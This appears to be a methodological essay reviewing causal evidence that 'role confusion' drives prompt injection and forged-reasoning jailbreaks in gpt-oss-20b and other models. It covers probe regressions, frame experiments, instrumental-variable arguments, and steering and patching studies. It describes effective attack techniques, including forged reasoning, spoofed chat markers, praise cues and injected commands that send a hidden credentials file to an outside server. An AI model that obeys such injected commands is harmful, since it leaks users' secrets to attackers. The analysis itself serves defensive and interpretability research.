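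Noise also flattens the slope, so a slope below 1.5 would not by itself be evidence against mediation. In the same row, where less than half of the variance in the reading is real, pure mediation would produce a within-style slope of about 0.7. An analyst who knew the amount of noise could correct for this. To estimate it, they could train two probes on separate halves of the neutral web text and measure how well the readings agree among texts of one style. This comparison would reveal random error from training but miss any error that both probes share, such as sensitivity to wording unrelated to the role variable.

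The outcome is also noisy, because a single sampled answer shows only whether the attack succeeded that time. A text that works 60% of the time will often get the same result as one that works 90% of the time. Sampling several answers per text and using the success rate would reduce this noise without changing the probe.

Ye and colleagues say on their project page that many models do not separate the reasoning role from the others along a linear direction, but that gpt-oss-20b separates all roles especially well. Both they and Mogford used gpt-oss-20b to study forged reasoning. A null result on this model would therefore be harder to blame on a poor probe than the same result on most other models. However, a strong correlation on gpt-oss-20b might not carry over to those other models.

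### What a null result could show

If a well-powered test found a slope near zero within each style, the rising curve across the 626 attempts would add no evidence beyond the destyling result. The averages already show that the reasoning style raises both CoTness and success, and those two effects would be enough to produce the curve. A monitor based on the probe could still flag forged reasoning, but its readings would not help identify which forgeries were likely to work.

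Such a result would also rule out the simple version of mediation, in which every increase in the variable makes success more likely and the probe tracks the variable well. It would not rule out mediation through a threshold. Suppose an attack succeeds 85% of the time when the internal variable exceeds a certain level and 10% of the time otherwise, and that the variable exceeds this level in every original forgery and in no destyled one. Style then affects success only through the variable, but variation within each style never crosses the threshold, so the correlation within each style is zero.

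Testing for a threshold requires texts near it. The forgeries with only their syntax changed average 42% CoTness and 26% success, so they are probably better candidates than the originals or the fully destyled versions. If there is a threshold, the probe reading should predict success among these texts, even if it doesn't among the others. If it fails to predict success here too, in a large enough sample, the variable could still mediate style's effect on success only if the probe measured it very poorly.

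### What a positive result could show

A reliable positive slope within each style would show that the probe reading contains information about success that the style label does not. CoTness would then predict success for some reason beyond separating styled texts from plain ones. Style could still be a common cause of the reading and success, because texts with the same label can differ in how strongly they have the style.

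Extending the invented example shows this. Suppose half of the 100 styled texts imitate reasoning strongly and half weakly. Of the strong imitations, 90% have a high reading and 80% succeed. Of the weak ones, 70% have a high reading and 40% succeed. The reading does not affect success in either half. Overall, 80 of the 100 texts still have a high reading and 60 still succeed. But 50 of the 80 texts with a high reading succeed (63%), compared with 10 of the 20 with a low reading (50%). This is a gap of about 13 points within the style, even though the reading has no effect.

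Forged reasoning is likely to vary in how well it imitates the target, since a language model wrote each forgery separately. The forgeries also differ in length, which may affect both the probe reading and jailbreak success. An analyst could add passage length and a measure of style strength, such as a count of sentence fragments and typical phrases, to the regression. Comparing several forgeries for the same request would remove differences between requests.

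The size of the slope within a style would then help distinguish mediation from a common cause. A common cause that works through leftover differences in style could produce almost any positive slope, depending on how strongly those differences affect the reading and the outcome. Mediation predicts a slope equal to the one between the style averages after correction for noise. A match would be unlikely by chance, but style strength could still produce one if it shifted the reading and the outcome in the same proportion within a style as between styles. If the slope stayed the same after the analyst controlled for style strength, length and request, that explanation would be less plausible, and any remaining common cause would have to be unmeasured.

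## Experiments that keep the command fixed and change its frame

Destyling rewrites the passage that the probe scores, so a side effect of the rewrite could explain the result. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by putting the same command inside many different frames (short pieces of surrounding text) and scoring only the command. Charles Ye considers this their cleaner causal evidence and defends it with an argument from economics.

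### One command in 212 frames

The experiment tested ordinary prompt injection against an agent, gpt-oss-20b, that could run shell commands in a workspace with a hidden file of simulated credentials. The user asked it to summarise a webpage that contained a command to send that file to an outside server. If role confusion explains such attacks, the agent should obey more often when Userness is high.

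Destyling was no use here, because users have no uniform style to remove. Rewording the command would also have been a problem, because a reworded command might succeed only because it no longer resembles a kind of attack the model met in training. Ye and colleagues distinguish resisting an injection by recognising such an attack from resisting it by recognising that the text came from a tool.

The experimenters therefore varied the frame, using 212 in total. Of these, 73 describe in plain words where the text comes from, and 42 use 14 other models' markers for user, assistant or tool text. Another 67 slightly change the capitals or spacing of such markers, and 30 are controls that name no role. For each of 1,000 trials, the experimenters drew a frame and one of ten Wikipedia pages at random, so each frame had just under five trials on average.

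They averaged Userness over only the command's tokens, at a middle layer. The command is the same in every trial, so differences in the reading come from the surrounding text. About 24% of the frames declare the user as the source, and these frames fill the entire top 5% of the Userness ranking, or about 11 places. If the reading were unrelated to the declared role, this would happen in fewer than one in a million rankings.

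Attack success rose with Userness, from 2% in the lowest quantile to 70% in the highest. The command was the same throughout, so its harmfulness and wording cannot explain this rise. The changes to the frame could have affected the agent in several ways.

### What the regression holds fixed

Frames that declare the user might just be better attacks that also happen to raise Userness. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of success on Userness and declared role:

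log [P / (1 − P)] = −2.16 + 6.01·U + 0.84·(declares user) − 0.64·(declares tool)

P is the probability of success, U is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, and frames that declare the assistant are the baseline. The coefficient on Userness has a standard error of 1.30 and a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 8.6. Raising Userness by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. For a frame that declares the assistant, the fitted success rate rises from 10% at a Userness of 0 to 70% at 0.5.

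Userness predicts success among frames that declare the same role, and the estimate is well above zero. Ye and colleagues describe the regression as controlling for "template variant", but it controls only for the declared role. Two frames that both declare the user can still differ in whether they use a sentence or a marker, whether they mark the end of the command, and how conspicuous they look. Clustering the standard errors by frame accounts for the tendency of trials with the same frame to turn out alike, but it leaves the estimate at 6.01 and does not remove these differences. Ye and colleagues also do not say how they coded the 30 controls. If the baseline includes them, it mixes frames that declare the assistant with frames that declare nothing.

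The paper gives too little attention to the coefficients on declared role. At equal Userness, the odds of success are about 4.4 times as high for frames that declare the user as for frames that declare a tool, which is about the same effect as a 25-point difference in Userness. If frames affected success only through the internal variable, and the probe measured that variable accurately, the declared role should add nothing to a regression that includes Userness. The gap could therefore be a direct effect of the frame, or it could come from noise in the probe, because the declared role would then carry information about the variable that the probe reading lacks.

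A stricter analysis would compare trials that use the same frame on different pages. Userness would then vary only with the page text, so the frame could not confound the comparison. But five trials per frame are too few for this, and the pages might affect compliance independently of userness.

### The argument against a common cause

Ye, writing as charlescye, argues that the correlation between Userness and attack success is causal. Either role confusion causes success, success causes role confusion, or a third factor causes both. He rules out the second possibility because the experimenters measure Userness before the agent generates anything.

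He then sets out three conditions that a third factor would have to meet. It must vary with the real role tags when the text stays the same, because the probes learned to detect that variation. A false declaration of role must be able to induce it. It must also influence compliance, because success changes while the command does not. He argues that any realistic factor that meets all three conditions "is either role identity or a component of role identity".

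The topic of the request, its harmfulness and the quality of any supporting argument are constant across the frames, so none of them can be the common cause of probe readings and jailbreak success.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a single internal factor must change with the frame, raise Userness and make the agent comply. The frame could instead act through two separate features. Suppose a frame that names the user strengthens a role feature, which raises Userness and has no other effect. Suppose the same frame also makes the command look like a separate message, and that this makes the agent comply but doesn't affect Userness. Userness and success would then rise together because the frame causes both, even though neither feature does.

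The first condition is also stricter than it needs to be. A feature that never varied in the probe's training data can still raise the probe's reading if its direction overlaps with the probe's, as with the separate tag and style features described earlier. To exclude a common cause, Ye must also assume that frames have no important effect on compliance except through perceived role. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and Ye appeals to the method that relies on it, instrumental variables.

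### How instruments work

The standard treatment is *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996), which uses the example of how military service in the Vietnam era affected later mortality. Comparing veterans with other men is unreliable, because the men who served may have differed in health or background. But the United States drafted men by a lottery over dates of birth, and a low lottery number made service more likely. The lottery number is an instrument because it shifts the suspected cause, military service, by chance, and the analyst examines what happens to the outcome, mortality.

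An instrument must meet four conditions. Relevance means that it shifts the suspected cause. Independence means that it is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, which the lottery ensures by drawing numbers at random. Exclusion means that it affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. This would fail if men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft and the extra education changed their health. Monotonicity means that it never pushes anyone the wrong way, so no man would serve if he drew a high number but stay out if he drew a low one.

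The estimate is then a ratio:

effect = (difference in average outcome) / (difference in average exposure)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a low lottery number raises the share of men who serve from 20% to 35% and raises mortality from 2.00% to 2.15%. Dividing the 0.15-point increase in mortality by the 15-point increase in service implies that service raises the risk of death by 1 percentage point. Under the four conditions, this is the average effect among men who served only because of their number. It doesn't tell us the effect on men who would have volunteered anyway.

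In the linear model used earlier, let Z be 1 for a frame that declares the user and 0 for one that declares a tool, so that V = aZ + e and Y = bV + cZ + u. The ratio equals

(ab + c)/a = b + c/a

which is the effect of the internal variable, b, if exclusion holds and c is zero. Random choice of the frame gives this estimate a real advantage over regression within a style. An unmeasured cause that makes e and u correlate biases the regression, but it leaves the ratio alone because it has no connection to Z. Random noise in the probe also averages out of the denominator.

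### The frame as an instrument

Ye describes his approach as instrumental variables mixed with a randomised encouragement design, in which researchers encourage a behaviour at random but cannot force it. He compares it to *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001). That paper used the death rates of early European settlers as an instrument for the quality of a country's institutions, to estimate how institutions affect income today. The obvious objection is that the diseases that killed settlers might also lower incomes directly.

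The case for independence is much stronger in the frame experiment than in the colony study, because the experimenters chose each frame at random and disease was not randomly assigned to colonies. The frames are also clearly relevant, since those that declare the text to be the user's make up most of the top of the Userness ranking.

Monotonicity is easier to check here than in most human studies. A man receives one lottery number, and nobody can observe what he would have done with another. In this experiment, a researcher can put every frame on every page and take all 2,120 readings without letting the agent act. This would show whether declaring the user lowers Userness on any page.

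An instrumental analysis would use the declared role as the instrument and compare Userness and success between frames that declare different roles, but the published regression adjusts for declared role, which removes that comparison. The remaining variation is in sentences, markers, capitals and spacing, together with any variation from the pages. These differences are the most likely to affect the agent other than through Userness. The coefficient of 6.01 is therefore useful evidence that Userness predicts success, but it is not an instrumental estimate. Ye and colleagues report success by quantile of Userness and not by declared role, so the published numbers do not give the ratio either.

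### Other ways a frame could affect compliance

The exclusion condition, that a frame affects compliance only through Userness, is in doubt. A frame may make the command more prominent, so that an agent picking out the main points of a long page is more likely to take account of it. It may separate the command from the surrounding article, so that the command looks like a complete message instead of a stray sentence. It may also make the command look more like an instruction. One of the frames with the lowest Userness presents the command as the argument of a software call, where it resembles a search query more than an instruction. An agent could ignore the command there regardless of which author it attributed it to.

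A frame could also change whether the model recognises an attack. Keeping the command fixed removes one source of recognition, but Ye and colleagues note that borrowing another model's chat markers is a known jailbreaking technique. Recognition probably works against the effect they found, because a false claim to be the user looks more suspicious than a tool label. General suspicion may also matter little for these models. A reply in the comments on *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection*, the forum version of Ye's write-up, describes a rerun of the forged-reasoning attack with a system prompt that warned of spoofed reasoning. Success stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b and fell from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on o4-mini.

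Exclusion cannot be taken for granted, because gpt-oss-20b processes text from left to right, and a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it. Text after the command can therefore change what the agent does without changing the command's Userness. The first agent experiment by Ye and colleagues probably contains an example. They compared a command alone with the same command plus a paragraph of forged reasoning, which raised success on gpt-oss-20b from 26% to at least 56%. In their published example, the forged reasoning follows the command, so the command's Userness is the same in both versions.

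Ye and colleagues attribute the increase to the forged paragraph, which averaged 84% CoTness, so the result is compatible with role confusion. But it still shows that nearby text can more than double an attack's success without changing the command's probe reading. The same fact suggests a test of exclusion, because frames that open identically but end differently must give the command the same Userness on the same page. If their success rates differ, the ending affects success in a way that the command's Userness does not capture.

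Changing only the role that a given format names would hold prominence and separation nearly constant. The existing frames seem to allow this, since three roles for each of 14 models would make exactly the 42 frames in that group. At just under five trials per frame, each role has about 66 trials, so the difference in success between user and tool markers would have a standard error of around 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a difference of 25 points or more. A frame that puts a conspicuous border around the command and gives it a label unrelated to any role would test the opposite case, in which prominence rises but no role is declared.

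*Readable Before Actionable* (2026), a study of indirect prompt injection, includes a related control that tests probes on new content in which the usual association between role and format is reversed. An experimenter could do the same with frames by naming the user in a format that normally holds tool output. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) instead matches attacks with benign text in the same template. Its adapted role probes gave AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82 for Systemness on a Qwen and a Gemma model. The paper calls this analysis exploratory and distinguishes it from a test of Userness in tool results. Putting benign text in the 212 frames would show how high a frame raises Userness when there is no attack.

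Some cues raise Userness without naming a role. Ye and colleagues mention on their project page that opening an injection with praise makes it read as more user-like and succeed more often. Swearing has the same effect, especially when the real user has sworn earlier in the conversation. These cues add no label or border, so formatting cannot explain their effects. However, praise might make a model more agreeable in other ways, and the page gives no success rates.

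### Rivals to perceived role, or parts of it

Ye can reply that some of these alternatives are part of role identity. The user role is meant to mark text the model should act on, so on this view, a frame that makes a command more like an instruction also makes it more like user text. *Readable Before Actionable* defines source role this way, as whether a command is an authorised instruction or data to process.

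Under his own first condition, role identity is whatever changes when real tags change around identical text. Switching from a tool tag to a user tag is supposed to change whether the model treats the text as an instruction, so instruction-likeness counts as part of role. Separation and prominence should differ little between roles, because all the tags mark off their contents from the surrounding text, so these two are rivals to role identity. If frames work partly by making a command stand out, exclusion fails even on this generous definition of role.

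If Userness includes instruction-likeness, the explanation becomes that a model complies because it treats the text as an instruction, which comes close to restating that it complies. That explanation is also weaker than the paper's claim that the failure is one of perception. Ye and colleagues criticise earlier behavioural studies because those studies could not distinguish a model that mistakes a command's source from one that knows the source and obeys anyway. The frame experiment cannot distinguish the two either if Userness covers both who sent the text and whether to obey it.

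Commenters on *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection* draw similar distinctions. One, who had worked on marking roles more reliably, observes that a role is supposed to indicate both where information comes from and how far to trust it, and suggests that these are separate axes. In that commenter's work, models seemed in some ways to trust tools more than users, which is sensible when the tool returns the output of a program. Another commenter distinguishes identifying a role from granting it authority, and points out that a model could learn to identify roles without any change in its behaviour.

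The choice of definition affects what a developer should fix. If agents obey because they mistake the source, teaching them to track the source should reduce successful attacks. If a frame makes text look like an instruction and agents obey instructions from anywhere, an agent could represent the source correctly and still send the file. An experiment could distinguish these cases if it separately varied the source and how much the text looks like an instruction. For example, one frame could attribute the command to the user but present it as a quotation under discussion, and another could attribute it to a tool but present it as the next step of the task.

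### Comparing ratios from different rewrites

Researchers with several instruments for the same cause can check them against one another. Each instrument has its own a and c, so each gives its own ratio, b + c/a. If exclusion holds for every instrument, every c is zero. If the effect is also linear and the same for every text, all the ratios should equal b, apart from sampling error. Clearly different ratios would mean that at least one instrument is invalid or that the effect is not constant.

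Ye treats destyling as an instrument too, though a weaker one. The four partial rewrites of forged reasoning and the full rewrite supply five versions of it. Dividing each fall in attack success by the matching fall in CoTness gives:

| Change to the forged reasoning | Fall in CoTness (points) | Fall in ASR (points) | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 14 | 19 | 1.36 | 0.8 to 1.9 |
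| Five phrases | 19 | 19 | 1.00 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Pronouns | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | −1.2 to 2.7 |
| Syntax | 37 | 35 | 0.95 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Full destyling | 59 | 51 | 0.86 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The intervals assume 313 independent attempts in each condition and ignore any error in CoTness. They all overlap, and the results are compatible with a single ratio of about 0.84 (p ≈ 0.24 in a joint test under the same assumptions). The pronoun edit provides almost no evidence for a single ratio, because its two changes are so small that rounding to whole percentages alone could put its ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3.

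The two discrepancies in the published figures matter more here than for the straight line. If full destyling leaves 29% CoTness instead of 20%, its ratio rises from 0.86 to 1.02, which is harmless. The uncertain baseline is a bigger problem because all five ratios depend on it. Suppose the other rows describe gpt-oss-20b but its true baseline is 85%, consistent with the success rate of more than 80% reported elsewhere in the paper. The ratios then become 3.1, 2.3, 6.8, 1.6 and 1.3, and no longer agree. If every row is an average over six models, none of the ratios estimates b for any single model.

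Even reliable agreement would be limited evidence for exclusion, because the ratios also agree if c/a is the same for every rewrite, just as the points then fall on a straight line. c/a could plausibly be the same here because the edits overlap. The five-phrase edit includes the one-phrase edit, full destyling probably includes most of both, and the same model made them all. Disagreement would not prove that exclusion fails, either. If success rises steeply over one range of CoTness and slowly over another, small edits near the top of the scale will give different ratios from a full rewrite even when style acts only through the internal variable.

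The frames would make better instruments. Each of the 14 chat formats could have its own ratio, calculated by comparing the success and Userness of its user marker with those of its tool marker. The formats differ in punctuation, length and how clearly they separate the command from the surrounding text, so their side effects are less likely to share one proportion than those of overlapping edits by a single rewriter. The readings and the behaviour would also come from the same model. The existing data include far too few trials for this, since five per frame give each difference in success a standard error of about 30 percentage points. With 200 trials per frame, or 5,600 runs for the user and tool markers, the standard error would fall to about 5 points.

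## Experiments that change activations and leave the text alone

Putting the same command in a new frame changes the surrounding text, which may affect the agent in several ways. Researchers can instead edit the model's activations as it processes the same tokens. Wording, length and formatting are then identical in both conditions, so they cannot explain a difference in behaviour. An edit could also create a condition that rewriting cannot, Y(1, V(0)), in which the text keeps its original style but the internal variable takes the value it would have for the destyled text.

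### Steering and patching

Most of these edits target the residual stream, the running total that carries each token's activation through the network. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. Activation patching takes its values from a donor, a second run of the same model on a different text. If Δ is the donor's activation minus the original, a full patch gives h + Δ, which is simply the donor's activation. A subspace patch copies only part of the difference. Along a single direction v of length 1, it gives

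h′ = h + (v·Δ)v

This is steering in which the strength comes from the donor text, so the activation moves only as far along v as a real text would move it.

Suppose v carried the model's whole representation of who is speaking. An experimenter could run the model on a forgery written in the reasoning style and replace the activation's value along v with the value from the destyled version. Attack success should fall to about the destyled rate if style works only through that representation, and should not change if style is a common cause.

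### Three checks

A null result is informative only if the set-up can change the outcome. Experimenters therefore need a positive control, which is another edit at the same place that does turn refusals into compliance or the reverse. Without one, a null result may come from an edit that is too weak, a badly chosen layer or a bug.

If an edit to the activations changes the model's behaviour, a random edit of the same size should not. This specificity control matters most when the edit makes a jailbreak fail, because almost any disturbance might break a fragile jailbreak. A random edit is much less likely to turn a refusal into a competent harmful answer.

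Random vectors are a lenient control. An activation in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 dimensions, and a random vector in that space typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction. Adding one therefore hardly moves the activation along the few directions that matter most to later layers. A vector of the same length taken from real texts that differ in topic would be a stricter control.

Attack success counts harmful answers, so a model that produces gibberish looks perfectly safe. Experimenters therefore also have to confirm that the model still writes sensible text and can do ordinary tasks after they change its activations.

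*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that was obeying an injection. The experimenters replaced its activation at the last token of the prompt with the average from runs where it had resisted, and counted how often it stopped complying. Any large enough change might disrupt the model, so they also ran controls at the most effective layer. Even a specific effect would not identify role as the cause, because the average from resistant runs contains everything that distinguishes resisting from complying.

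### Mogford's steering experiment

Mogford ran the direct test on gpt-oss-20b with his 16 pairs of styled and destyled forgeries. He added the probe's reasoning direction at two places, the point where the probe takes its reading and the residual stream. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which adapts these probes to other models, describes them as reading a normalised copy of the activation just before it enters one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The choice of place matters because editing that copy changes only what that MLP adds to the residual stream, which still carries the original activation.

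The first results favoured a common cause. With CoTness at about 0.93 in both conditions, the destyled texts succeeded 25% of the time and the styled texts 75%. A gap that large between two groups of 16 would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If the reading were the internal variable, the 25% would estimate Y(0, V(1)), the success rate of destyled text with the variable at its styled level, and raising the variable would have had no effect.

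In comparisons with other vectors, a random vector changed neither the reading nor the behaviour, and the probe's user direction changed CoTness but not behaviour. The model stayed coherent except at extreme strengths, where it broke down in the same way whether the push was up or down.

The positive control then failed. Mogford built a vector from the difference in activations between injections that had succeeded and injections the model had refused, which should have been well suited to changing compliance. Pushing destyled texts far into the "comply" region lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, when it should have raised it. Pushing styled forgeries far into the "refuse" region lowered theirs only from 75% to 62%. Across the whole range, the correlation between the induced compliance score and attack success was about 0.04. Mogford withdrew his conclusion because the set-up could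 not test the role vector if even a vector built to change compliance could not move behaviour.

That was the right decision, although the failed control is imprecise. The fall from 75% to 62% is a net change of two questions out of 16. If exactly two changed, the true share of questions that this push would change could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. A commenter on his post suggested that the steering might have been too weak, but he had already strengthened it until the model broke down, so there was little room to go further.

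The compliance vector may also have been poor. If Mogford built it from the same 32 texts, it would largely have captured style, because 12 of the 16 successes were styled and 12 of the 16 failures were destyled. A direction already known to control refusal would have been a better positive control. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single direction approximately mediates refusal in conventional chat models. If such a direction had no effect on gpt-oss-20b, that would suggest either that the steering set-up was faulty or that the model handles refusal differently.

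### Why a good probe can steer badly

Ye, writing as charlescye, says that Mogford's analysis matches his team's findings. He regards the probe directions as downstream measurements of the role feature. The team's early steering results looked promising but were not robust, and the team did not test much further. He adds that the usual way to show that a feature causes behaviour is to change it in activation space, which requires the true causal vector, and the team does not have it.

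Even a well-trained probe can point away from the feature it measures, because training rewards it for cancelling noise. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and changing the role raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. Both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the variation is Gaussian and the same for both roles, logistic regression finds the direction

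w ∝ Σ⁻¹d = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.9)

where d is the difference between the role averages and Σ is the covariance of the noise. The probe subtracts the second coordinate because doing so removes most of the noise from the first, and that makes it more accurate.

Adding w to an activation raises the first coordinate by 1 and lowers the second by 0.9, although in ordinary texts the two tend to rise and fall together. This raises the probe's reading by construction, but it also gives the model an activation unlike any it normally processes. Adding d would change the activation exactly as a change of role does. The vector d is called a difference of means, and later experimenters used it instead of the probe's direction for steering.

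### Swapping whole passages

Mogford next tried patching, copying the destyled passage's activations into the styled run at layers 8, 12 and 16. The styled and destyled prompts for each question begin identically, so the forged passage starts at the same token in both. Attack success fell from 75% to 25%, and the answers remained coherent. Ten of the 16 questions changed outcome, so nine attacks stopped working and one started to work.

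The full swap passes the positive control, as expected, because it comes close to showing the model the destyled text. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying every position of one layer from one text into another of the same length has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Mogford copied only the forged passage, so later tokens could still carry some information they had picked up from the styled version at lower layers. The swap lowered success to the destyled rate, but it also carried over any side effects of the rewriting. Patching avoids those side effects only when the experimenter copies a part of the activation that excludes them.

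He therefore tried to copy only the role information. His role subspace had four dimensions, as expected for a probe that distinguishes five roles only by the differences between their weight vectors. Patching this subspace alone changed the activations too little to affect behaviour. Patching everything outside it changed them too much for the effect to be specific. He then amplified the role patch until it was large enough to affect behaviour and compared it with an equally amplified patch in a random four-dimensional subspace. The reductions in attack success did not differ detectably (p = 0.6). A random change the size of the full swap also suppressed the attacks as much as the real swap did (p = 1.0).

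Random changes are a lenient control, so failing to beat them is a serious result. It suggests that the jailbreaks are fragile and that patching broke them by moving the activations somewhere unusual, whatever the direction. Mogford thinks the attacks fail because the activations leave the region of confident, styled text, regardless of where they end up.

The p-values do not show that role and random patches are equally effective. With 16 paired questions, an exact test reaches the 5% level only if at least six questions change in one direction, even when none change in the other. A role patch that stopped three or four more attacks than a random one would not have produced a significant difference. The reverse swap, which copies styled activations into a destyled run, would be a better test of specificity because random damage is unlikely to make a refused attack succeed.

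Besides the greedy decoding and the weaker style results at layer 12, Mogford notes that he studied only one model and that part of the CoTness gap between styled and plain texts comes from how he built the forgeries.

### The 95% outside the role axis

Besides the within-style result, Mogford's only other evidence for a common cause is that about 95% of the difference between the styled and destyled activations lies outside the probe's role axis. This is weak evidence, because the share would be high under almost any hypothesis. The two passages use different words, and activations encode the words themselves, their grammar and their position, none of which has to lie along a role direction.

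What matters is how strongly later layers respond to each part. For small changes, the effect on compliance splits into two terms:

effect ≈ g·Δ_role + g·Δ_rest

Here g is the gradient, which measures how much compliance changes per unit of movement in each direction. Suppose the whole difference has length 10 and 5% of its squared length is in the role part. The role part then has length 2.2 and the rest 9.7. If later layers respond equally to both, role accounts for about 19% of the effect. If they respond 40 times as strongly to the role part, role accounts for 90%.

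How much role information the 5% represents also depends on whether it is a share of squared length or of plain length, which Mogford does not specify. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 2,880-dimensional space would contain about 0.14% of the squared length. If the 5% is a share of squared length, the role subspace holds about 36 times as much as expected by chance, so style clearly does shift the role reading. If it is a share of plain length, the role subspace holds only 0.25% of the squared length, less than twice the chance level.

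### A steering vector taken from two frames

Participants in the CAMBRIA programme reported the first clearly positive steering result. Their August 2026 follow-up suggested repairing models by lowering Userness. They argue that probe directions are suited to prediction rather than control, and that a single axis may not capture something as varied as style. They therefore worked on ordinary agent injections, where the relevant role is the user's.

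They reused the task and model of the frame experiment, with two versions of the webpage. One declared the hidden command to be user text and the other declared it to be tool output, both with markers from other models' chat formats. At layer 11, they averaged the activations of the command's tokens in each version and took the difference:

v = average under the user declaration − average under the tool declaration

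They then rescaled this vector to the size of the residual stream and added multiples of it at layer 11. Userness, measured by a role probe at layer 14, approached 1 when the added vector was less than half the size of the stream. The experimenters concede that this is unsurprising because the probe is only three layers later. More importantly, with the tool declaration still in the text, attack success rose steadily from nearly 0% to nearly 80% as they added larger multiples. Subtracting the vector in the user-declared version lowered success to nearly 0%. They ran 50 trials at each multiple.

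This set-up needs no separate positive control, because the increase already shows that it can change behaviour. A rate of 80% in 50 trials has a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, well above the starting rate. The increase also shows that the agent was still coherent enough to carry out the steps needed to send the file. The decrease does not show this, because an agent too confused to follow any instruction would also fail to send the file, and the write-up does not report how often the steered agent still completed its summary.

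To test specificity, the experimenters compared v with a random vector, using 20 trials at each strength. If the random vector never succeeded in 20 trials, its true success rate would be below about 17%, so a control of this size is large enough to support a claim about an 80% effect. But a random vector can only rule out that any disturbance to the activations would have the same effect, and cannot show that the useful part of v concerns role. A better control would be a vector of the same length built from two frames that differ in layout but declare the same role.

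The vector contains everything that the two declarations change in the command's activations. The markers share a purpose and probably much of their layout, so some of the formatting differences should cancel, but they may still differ in how much they make the command look like an instruction. By layer 11, the command's tokens may also encode the model's intention to obey, and adding that signal to another run would raise success regardless of what originally caused it. But because the vector comes only from the command's tokens, it leaves out anything the agent would learn by attending directly to the declaration. The declaration changes the command's representation in a way that is enough to change what the agent does.

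The strength of the push limits what the experiment can show about ordinary attacks. A push used to estimate the indirect effect should match the shift that a real declaration causes. Adding v at its original length to the tool-declared version would do this on average, but the experimenters measured strength as a fraction of the stream's size. If declarations shift the activations by 10% of that size, a push of 40% is four times too large. Success at v's original length would be the figure to compare with success under the user declaration.

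These results do not contradict Mogford's, because the two experiments used different roles, vectors and tasks. The CAMBRIA group did not steer CoTness. Their method extracts the change that a declaration or tag produces, and they expect that change to matter little for reasoning, where style has the larger effect. A reply to their post, evidently from the role confusion team, mentions five people who had written to say that steering did not work, all of whom had tested only forged reasoning. It is unclear whether those attempts included a positive control.

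### The same question in other models

*CounterSteer* (2026), which develops steering as a defence against injections in tool output, compares two models. Steering along the role axis alone changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b, which agrees with the CAMBRIA result, but did not change it on a Qwen3-30B model at a matched strength. Another direction, derived from the model's behaviour, did change attack success on Qwen. This positive control makes the null result on Qwen much more informative than Mogford's.

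The probe readings differed in the same way. On gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers tested. Yet in 96% of samples, the probe still rated the injected text as more like tool output than user text. An attack can apparently succeed by moving the representation only part of the way toward user text. On Qwen3-30B, the relationship was reversed and too weak to be predictive, with differences of at most 0.16 in log-odds, or a factor of about 1.2 in the odds.

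*CounterSteer* concludes that the role reading is a "model-specific correlate", which fits the evidence from these two models. Ye and colleagues had found that user-style text keeps 76% Userness under tool tags in a Qwen3-30B model. Style can therefore dominate the probe reading in a model where pushing along the role axis does not change compliance. However, the estimate of Qwen's role axis may have been poor, and a better one might have changed compliance.

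A direction can be easy to read at a layer where editing it has little effect. *Readable Before Actionable* uses 100 pairs of texts on Qwen-2.5-7B and patches either the component of the activation along a role direction or everything else. A probe could decode role at earlier layers than those where patching the role component strongly affected which tool the model chose. The donor and recipient texts called for different tools, so the test measures the model's sensitivity to that direction, not the effect of changing role alone.

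### Steering with probes for jailbreak success

Probes trained to predict jailbreak success directly, instead of role, can also guide steering. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts for *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (The product is 10,500, so the total may include the unaltered requests.) For five open-weight models, they trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the attempt would succeed. The probes were 70% to over 80% accurate on new attempts that used the same methods, compared with 50% for guessing.

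The probes did much worse on a method absent from training. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79% across probe types and models, and many probes scored below chance. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes cannot detect. If they are right, a role feature that explained forged reasoning and fake user commands might not explain jailbreaks that work by encoding the request or asking for a story.

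For the interventions, they used 100 plain harmful requests with no attack attached. At a middle layer, they changed the activations of every token in the prompt and the answer. The linear version adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector. The other main version uses an MLP probe, a small neural network with eight hidden units, and adjusts each activation step by step until the probe's output approaches a target. Averaged over the five models, the rates of harmful compliance were:

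| Change to activations | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Toward predicted success, MLP probe | 41.0% |
| Toward predicted success, linear probe | 27.8% |
| None | 21.0% |
| Away from predicted success, linear probe | 15.2% |
| Away from predicted success, MLP probe | 4.8% |

The strongest ordinary jailbreak for each model averaged 49.4%. The experimenters limited the size of every change so that scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, and their judge did not count incoherent answers as successes, so the interventions pass the coherence check reasonably well. However, the main comparison is with no intervention and does not include a random change of equal size. The lack of this control matters less for the increase to 41% than for the reductions.

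The linear push raised compliance by only 7 points, about the size of the margins of error on the two rates. A weak effect from adding one fixed vector, as in Mogford's experiment, is therefore poor evidence that a model's internal state does not matter. But the MLP probe's larger effect does not by itself support Kirch and colleagues' inference that jailbreaks depend on nonlinear features. The MLP method computes a separate change for each activation, which could make it more effective whatever features the attacks use.

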